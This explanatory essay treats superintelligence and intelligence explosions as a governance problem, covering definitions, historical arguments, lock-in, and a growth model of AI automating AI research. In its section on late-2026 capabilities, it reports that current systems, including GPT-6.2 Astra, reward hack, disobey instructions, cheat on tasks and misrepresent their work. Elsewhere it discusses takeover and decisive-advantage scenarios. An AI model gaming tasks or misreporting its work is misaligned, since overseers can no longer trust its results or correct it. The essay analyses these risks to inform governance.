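# Superintelligence and the technological singularity as a governance problem

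## What superintelligence, the singularity and the transition mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains. None exists today. The idea that engineers could build one, and that the world would soon change beyond recognition, is about as old as the electronic computer. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, science fiction writers and a few computer scientists. It is now a practical question for governments because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out, the leading AI companies aim to automate the research that improves their own systems. The paper's co-authors include senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

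### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is nowhere near AGI, because it cannot do other tasks such as drafting a letter. Superintelligence lies far above AGI on the same scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the term. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) defined it as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain", without specifying by how much. He counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence. In his 2014 book of the same name, he treated wisdom separately, imagining an organisation that can solve almost any technical problem but still neglects the precautions that would save it from ruin.

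The book divides superintelligence into three forms, which Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs at ten thousand times the biological rate. It would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. Bostrom imagined a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there.

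A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Humans have complex language and other apes do not; a mind with another faculty as useful as language, which humans lack, would be a quality superintelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already distinguished speed from quality in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about faster minds, and that qualitatively smarter ones were a better guide to what would follow.

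Grace had doubts about collective superintelligence. A group has to divide its task into parts and spend effort on communication between them, while a single mind of comparable speed could do the same parts in turn. She also noted that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. One reader of her post disputed the idea that more people produce proportionally more geniuses, arguing that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in the eighteenth century but not a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. Another participant conceded that both explanations fit the known facts. That seems right, and it leaves open how much intelligence a society gains by adding minds.

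Bostrom argued that any one of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, so for most purposes the choice among them matters less than it appears to. He also expected machines to reach superintelligence before enhanced humans or better organisations. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can also copy a program in moments, and each copy keeps everything the original had learned, whereas every child has to learn anew.

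On one reading, the collective form of superintelligence already exists. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He has in mind something like a self-regulating collective. Bostrom allowed that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, but he tied the threshold to the present, so a system has to vastly outperform anything that exists now, including human civilisation. Weyl's usage is coherent, but it leaves no word for what people are worried about.

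### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers use "singularity" in at least three senses and often slide from one to another.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, the point where "our models must be discarded". He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, events will follow rules that no human model contains. He first noticed the effect among science-fiction authors, who found that they could no longer write believable stories set more than a few decades ahead. The limit need not be total. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* objected that people might still draw simple conclusions about how such minds would behave, even if they couldn't understand the minds' inner life. Vinge himself discussed human extinction and several other outcomes, so he presumably thought that some things could be foreseen.

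The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized a different sense of "singularity" in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that each generation of technology helps build the next, so the pace of change keeps rising, and that around 2045 it will become so rapid that human life is permanently transformed. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the word in a similar sense earlier, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the remark and added that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, not of superhuman intellect.

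In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. If a system's capability doubled in one year, again in six months, then in three, and so on, it would pass every finite level within two years. Kurzweil's steady exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however steep it gets. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works with equations that do, but he is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Researchers expect some limit to stop the real process first, and they find the equations useful for the period before that.

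The forecasting senses of "technological singularity" share the idea of a point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that ordinary forecasting fails, and this is the term's most useful meaning. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, with years of advances compressed into months or less. An explosion might bring about a singularity, but superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Bostrom's 2009 essay allowed for a gradual transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, spread over many projects. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, since laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time.

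The transition is the period from today's AI to a world in which superintelligence exists and its effects have settled. It could last months or decades, and it includes the time before superintelligence, when people can still choose among several courses.

### The idea from Turing to Bostrom

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (Turing, 1951). Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* quotes this line alongside a similar warning from his nephew.

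In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the century ended. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. That claim is in tension with the condition about control, because people may not have learned to control the machine by the time they need it.

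Vinge took up Good's argument at a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that no one could prevent the event, because automation confers such economic and military advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

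In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the idea as an argument with numbered premises, which let critics say which step they rejected. He argued, roughly, that there will be human-level AI, that the methods that produce it will soon produce AI above human level, and that this AI will in turn lead to superintelligence, unless something stops the process.

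Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider public. Bostrom argues that the fate of humankind would come to depend on superintelligent machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, but that humans get to make the first move. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) judged that Bostrom had refuted the view that the risks could wait. He also collected dissenting views, including that of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might stop progress once computers were about as intelligent as people, with quicker access to knowledge. Bengio is now a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, which treats superhuman AI as a serious possibility. This shows how far his view has moved, but not that his earlier suspicion was wrong.

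### What there is to govern

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. This is difficult because instructions leave things out. Brundage repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which a machine ordered to keep people safe and happy might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. It also matters whether the system is aligned with its makers or with humanity, since it could follow its makers faithfully and harm everyone else.

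An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term covers a future in which humans survive for ever as the powerless subjects of a tyrant or a machine, but not a war that kills millions and from which civilisation recovers.

Compute is the hardware and processing used to create AI systems (training) and to put them to work (running). The same chips can often do either. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the compute available to one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. Control over compute is therefore a large part of control over AI.

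Governance here means who decides whether, when and how superintelligence is built, who may build it, and how those decisions are enforced. The decision-makers might be legislatures, companies, or states acting together by treaty. Ord lists some possible restrictions on AI-driven AI research: close monitoring, a requirement of meaningful human control, a monthly limit on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels, or a ban on certain methods. A government could write any of these into law. A company could adopt any of them as policy, but it could also drop that policy when a rival pulls ahead.

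Enforcement is the harder part, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit if it cannot see when a company crosses it. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of the automation that Chan and colleagues describe could happen before any outsider knew of it. In 2014 Bostrom proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage thought the principle worthy but was unsure how much progress it represented, since calls to build values into technology were not new. He also noted that Bostrom's book stressed collaboration between AI projects without suggesting how to achieve it in a competitive market. Even a perfect alignment method would only let a developer choose a system's aims. Someone would still have to decide which developer goes ahead, with which aims, and whether others must wait.

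### What AI systems can do in late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. By May they wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, and by August they completed 26% of research and development work there with only high-level human supervision. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could finish only tasks that take experts seconds. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2, one of a new set of flagship models released in November, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) rightly labels this figure a vendor's claim. Scores are lower on harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of specialist work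 in fields such as chip design, biology and law on 2 November, before the new releases, and the best model scored 12%. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it bad at software engineering. An OpenAI researcher claims that this model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but he finds that it often fails to work out what the user wanted and is prone to reward hacking, which means producing whatever will score well instead of doing what the task was meant to achieve. Chan and colleagues report similar faults across current systems, which sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6, an earlier OpenAI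 model, failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced humans can complete in hours or days.

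## Would superintelligence be the most significant event in human history?

Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, but many leading AI researchers already expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces this expectation to the belief that AI will automate AI research. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Whether the expectation is right depends partly on what "significant" means. Writers use the word to mean that a change is large, that it is permanent, or that it ends human control over what happens next.

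### Size, permanence and control

Economists usually judge significance by the size of the change. In July 2026, a group that included sixteen Nobel laureates signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a short statement that AI's transformation of the economy could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and take far less time. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, had already predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact of this size over the next decade. Chan and colleagues go further and compare it with all other technology, writing that if an intelligence explosion happens, it could be "the most consequential technological development in history".

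An event's permanence is separate from the number of people it harms. A population may recover within a generation from a war that kills millions, while a fire that destroys the only copy of a book harms few people but causes a permanent loss.

In the preface to his 2014 book, Bostrom called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether people succeed or fail. He was thinking mainly of control, since the machines, or whoever commands them, would afterwards make the decisions that matter. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the problem as retaining power "forever" over entities far more powerful than humans. Vinge put it more bluntly in 1993, writing that soon after people gain the means to create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended", a line that *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses as its epigraph.

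These properties do not always occur together. A superintelligence might cure most diseases within a decade and then shut down on request, which would be an enormous change that left people in charge. Or a parliament might hand all its decisions to machines that barely change daily life, after which its own votes might no longer count.

### The "last invention"

The usual argument for the significance of superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

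1. Invention is one of the main drivers of history, and so far all invention has come from human intelligence.
2. Superintelligence would take over the inventing and do it much better and faster.
3. The effects would last.
4. Therefore its arrival would change history more than any earlier event has.

Bostrom defended the starting point in his 2009 essay by arguing that every technology, philosophical idea and scientific theory has passed through a human mind, and that human brain power is "arguably" the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. He needs the qualifier because epidemics, climate and institutions have also shaped history. But the argument still works if invention is one large cause among several, and the economic record gives good reason to think it is.

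Good's 1965 claim that such a machine would be the "last invention" people need to make is close to true by definition, since a superintelligence would be better than people at inventing. It does not follow that inventions would arrive quickly, or that people would want them.

Bostrom called superintelligence "the last invention biological man would ever need to make" without repeating Good's condition that the machine be docile, though he went on to say that the outcome might depend on how people design the system. The condition matters because people with a docile machine would stop inventing but still choose which inventions they want, and they would lose that choice if the machine did not stay docile. Superintelligence would therefore end human decision-making only if people failed to keep control or gave it away.

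The effects of superintelligence would probably last, at least in the weak sense that people rarely lose a useful invention once it has spread. The same is true of farming and printing, so ranking superintelligence above them requires showing that its effects would be much larger or much harder to reverse.

### Farming, industry and a century in a decade

Economic growth has sped up sharply twice before, with the arrival of farming and then of industry. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. A further jump within that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two past cases are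 weak evidence for a forecast, and the figure for hunter-gatherers rests on rough guesses about population. Still, the estimates weaken the objection that such growth is too strange to take seriously, because today's growth would have looked just as strange to a farming society.

Russell makes a more modest calculation of what general-purpose AI could achieve with existing technology alone, if it gave everyone on Earth the living standard of a person at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, he gives the extra income a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, or $6.8 quadrillion if the change is phased in over twenty years. The last tenfold rise in output per head took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, so the increase would only match what industry has already achieved, but it would happen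 faster. The calculation excludes anything superintelligence might invent. Russell also warns that companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than a decade as the world would make in a century at its recent pace. They start from the growth of "AI research effort", measured by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Each year, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the effort that AI can supply grows at least 25-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

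They then allow for diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. With both effects included, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year once it has matched the human total. Over a decade, that is a ten-million-fold increase, which would be enough for more than three centuries of progress.

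This calculation covers only thinking, and research also needs laboratories, trials and machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. The allowance is a guess and the weakest part of the estimate. If each new drug needs a trial of fixed length, a million times more thought will not shorten the trial. They reply that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine made no progress. That may be true, but a century of mathematics without new medicines would hardly resemble the century they ask readers to imagine. Their other replies are better. With so much thinking available, researchers would design each experiment to yield far more, and they would have strong reasons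 to run more experiments and build robots to carry them out.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People don't think any faster, so it is as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier course. Change this fast could therefore be momentous even if every invention were welcome.

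### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers as a group are less confident of a rapid change. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them about what would follow once machines could outperform people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The survey also described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. These answers had hardly changed since 2016. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress that more than half of the participants gave tenfold acceleration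 at least even odds. That emphasis is fair, but it should be read alongside the 20% figure for the first two years.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the next round of the AI Impacts survey, appeared in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date had been 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. When asked about the automation of every occupation, however, they gave a 50% chance by 2098, and the survey's organisers cannot fully explain the difference. About half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so many of them take seriously the possibility that the change would be permanent as well as large. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and employees of the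 leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers date from December 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at those companies.

Other forecasters expect less, at least for the next decade or so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century", which would not make it the most significant event in human history. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, expert forecasters and members of the public about economic growth. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a summary of their work in the newsletter Klement on Investing, even if AI advances rapidly by 2030, only AI industry specialists expect growth above 4% a year. Most of these forecasts concern AI in 2030 or 2040, whether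 or not superintelligence exists by then. They are evidence against a large change soon, but weaker evidence about what superintelligence would do if it came.

The economists' statement of July 2026 is compatible with such caution, because it describes what AI may do. It drew support from across the political spectrum and, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), had nearly 2,000 signatories within days. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) points out that the signatories include executives of the companies building the technology. He also objects to the phrase "our economy", because a few firms in two countries would collect most of the gains while people everywhere could lose jobs. Even if the transformation were the largest in history for the world as a whole, its effects could differ greatly from place to place.

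Some direct evidence of acceleration now exists, but it comes from AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate covers research at one company, and a doubling there is much smaller than a tenfold acceleration across all technology.

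### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that becomes very hard to reverse. Most past attempts at it have failed. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, calling this "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The conquest succeeded, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Regimes like Qin fall because rulers die, heirs quarrel, and officials and soldiers stop obeying.

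Suppose instead that the founder of a regime staffs the army, the police and the civil service with AI systems that follow the founder's instructions. These systems do not age, and an exact copy can replace a damaged one. No general can defect, and a strike by human officials changes nothing, so the regime might last as long as its machines did. Chan and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry, that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize or consolidate power.

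A well-meant lock-in could also go badly. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes a well-educated European in 1600 who took slavery and steep social hierarchy to be natural and just. If people of that time had been able to make their values permanent, many would have done so in good conscience. People now may have moral blind spots of their own, and a lock-in would keep them from finding out.

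In Bostrom's 2014 account, lock-in would occur because the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within humanity's reach. Not everyone accepts that such a lead is possible. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. If several powers had comparable systems, none could lock in the future alone, though they might still do so together or destroy it. Extinction is the surest form of lock-in, and it could happen without any power gaining a decisive advantage.

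### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and people and organisations adopting those products. The later stages are slow because firms have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took about forty years. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre raise a similar doubt, arguing that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change practice.

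AI's spread so far gives this objection only partial support. In *My AI Opinions*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of all knowledge work. He gives a 25% chance that it takes under three years and a 50% chance that it takes under ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread to most jobs, and early AI has spread faster than they did on nearly every measure he considers, including company revenue. He accepts that regulation could slow adoption considerably. Unlike the electric motor, a superintelligent system could also help with its own adoption, by redesigning factories or filling in regulators' forms.

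Even if superintelligence spreads slowly through the economy, that would affect the speed of the change more than its size. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and it still changed almost everything about how people live. Slow diffusion reduces the danger of lock-in, because it gives people time to notice mistakes and rivals time to catch up. But it offers less protection where a small group can act without waiting for the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues point to cyberspace, where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

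The deeper disagreement is about whether superintelligence is comparable to earlier inventions such as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they doubt that greater intelligence by itself brings the kind of power that Bostrom describes. If they are right, superintelligence would be one more major invention, and showing this would not require evidence about the pace of adoption. If they are wrong, electricity is a poor guide, because it cannot set its own goals as a superintelligence might.

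### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill thinks this is probably false, mainly because of a base rate. He takes Parfit's claim to mean that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that eventually spreads to the stars. He defines a person's influence as the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly now rather than investing it for later.

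If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is still one in a hundred million. Raising that second figure to 10% would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. MacAskill notes that a well-run medical trial with a significant result may provide a factor of about three, and that the case for living at a hinge of history rests on informal arguments about the future. He also finds the claim suspicious. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if people conclude that they live at the most important moment ever, their reasoning has probably gone wrong.

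One way it could go wrong, he suggests, is that people see the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant events. Li Si's advice is his example. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about lists of historical milestones, where progress can seem to converge on the present merely because older events have faded from memory. The paper allows, however, that a handful of the greatest milestones would still be remembered.

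Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not. If the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the million most influential people are one in 7,700 of everyone alive or still to come. A 10% chance of this would by itself raise the prior to about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. Mogensen's correction therefore makes the hinge claim far easier to believe, but reaching a 10% credence still takes strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 8,500.

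MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. Someone in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral views that now look terrible, so they would have done better to pass their resources on to people today. Because knowledge is still growing, he argues, people today should expect their successors to be more influential. Mogensen objects that this argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. Persuading people to become altruists counts as investment in MacAskill's scheme, yet he treats lasting changes to a society's values as a possible example of direct influence. The argument also has a problem if lock-in is possible, because better-informed successors can do little once the outcome is fixed. MacAskill recognizes this, but he counts the risk of lock-in as a separate reason to act early and leaves it out of his measure of influence.

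Both of MacAskill's arguments are about people, whereas the claim about superintelligence is about an event. Some generation has to live through the most significant event in history. The base rate is a reason to doubt that it is this generation, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence would be the event, whenever it arrives. People who lived through the event without any means of steering it would also not be influential in MacAskill's sense. He could therefore keep his earlier argument when he and Moorhouse later estimated that a century of progress in a decade is likely.

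MacAskill regards rapid growth as the best evidence on the other side. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot continue for long. Even at 2% a year, the economy in 10,000 years would produce 10 billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The present is therefore a very unusual period. People are working through possible inventions quickly, so they are more likely than most generations to find a decisive one. He accepts this, but adds that it does not distinguish the present century from others in the next few thousand years.

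## Could machine intelligence grow explosively, and how fast?

The faster AI improves on the way to superintelligence, the less time institutions have to deal with it. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. At the present pace of progress, a parliament that starts work when it first sees a danger might finish in time. If a year's worth of progress took five weeks, it almost certainly would not, and any useful preparation would have to be done beforehand.

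AI could improve AI by designing better hardware, but the gains would come slowly because new chips need factories that take years to build. A better algorithm can be used almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, one that happens with roughly the same stock of chips.

Good believed an explosion was certain once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress may slow down even if AI does all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask instead whether an acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that some writers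 apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback that drives growth faster than exponential.

### A model of the feedback loop

Chan and colleagues let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research labour that goes into improving it. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, this rate falls as A rises.

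Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a software advance halves the computing that each artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the contribution of labour by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls towards zero if r is below 1.

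Chan and colleagues draw on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI research, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software advances alone now take to double training efficiency.

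| Doubling | Length (months) | Total time elapsed (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 |

After about 17 months, software is about 500 times better than at the start and progress is more than ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that the artificial workforce would number about 20 million researchers from the beginning, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. They divide OpenAI's capacity of about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person one working day.

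The estimates of r are much less certain than the arithmetic. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third lies wholly above 1, so in the other two subfields the data are consistent with progress that fades even after full automation. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude measure. Their data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some of the progress they credit to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make their estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

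The averaged λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, which is how Ord describes the standard model. Keeping r the same but setting λ to 1 lowers β to 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. This modest change shows that r determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly.

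### Growth to infinity and the generation time

Each doubling in the model takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total. At that point, the equation gives infinitely good software. Ord asks what would have to be true for a real feedback loop to behave like this.

Ord starts from the simpler equation dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant. In the model of full automation, the exponent p, which he calls r, equals 1 + λ − β. This is a different quantity from the ratio λ/β, but it exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio does, so either one shows whether growth accelerates. With the numbers above, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

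An equation of this kind treats improvement as continuous, whereas real feedback arrives in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl grows in steps a tenth of a second apart. Likewise, an AI system has to find an improvement, and its developer has to build it into a successor, before the successor can find the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time".

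In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many doublings of computer speed to fit into a finite period. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, so all the doublings together take four years.

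Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times, meaning the time each loop takes, add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. Generation times can shrink towards zero without adding up to a finite total. For example, if successive loops took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit. The gain from each loop can be tiny, and can even shrink from one loop to the next, as long as the gains don't add up to a finite limit.

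A minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If each loop takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Its growth rate keeps rising, but its capability is finite at every date.

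Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortens each generation, settle into steep exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because of limits on silicon chips or available training data. A legislature would be too slow to keep up with either a singularity or a steep exponential, so the difference hardly matters to it. The length of a generation is still very important, because it limits how long anyone has to examine one system before it helps to build the next.

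The 17-month scenario is demanding compared with present training runs, which can take three months or more. In the scenario, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes half a month. If each doubling needed its own three-month run, progress would settle at one and a half times its starting pace and never become ten times as fast.

That assumption is too strict, because one run can incorporate several doublings' worth of ideas, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training. More efficient training also lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names long training runs as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion but finds plausible ways around them. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go. The 17 months should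 therefore be read as an estimate for the case where training time does not slow progress.

### What could slow the loop

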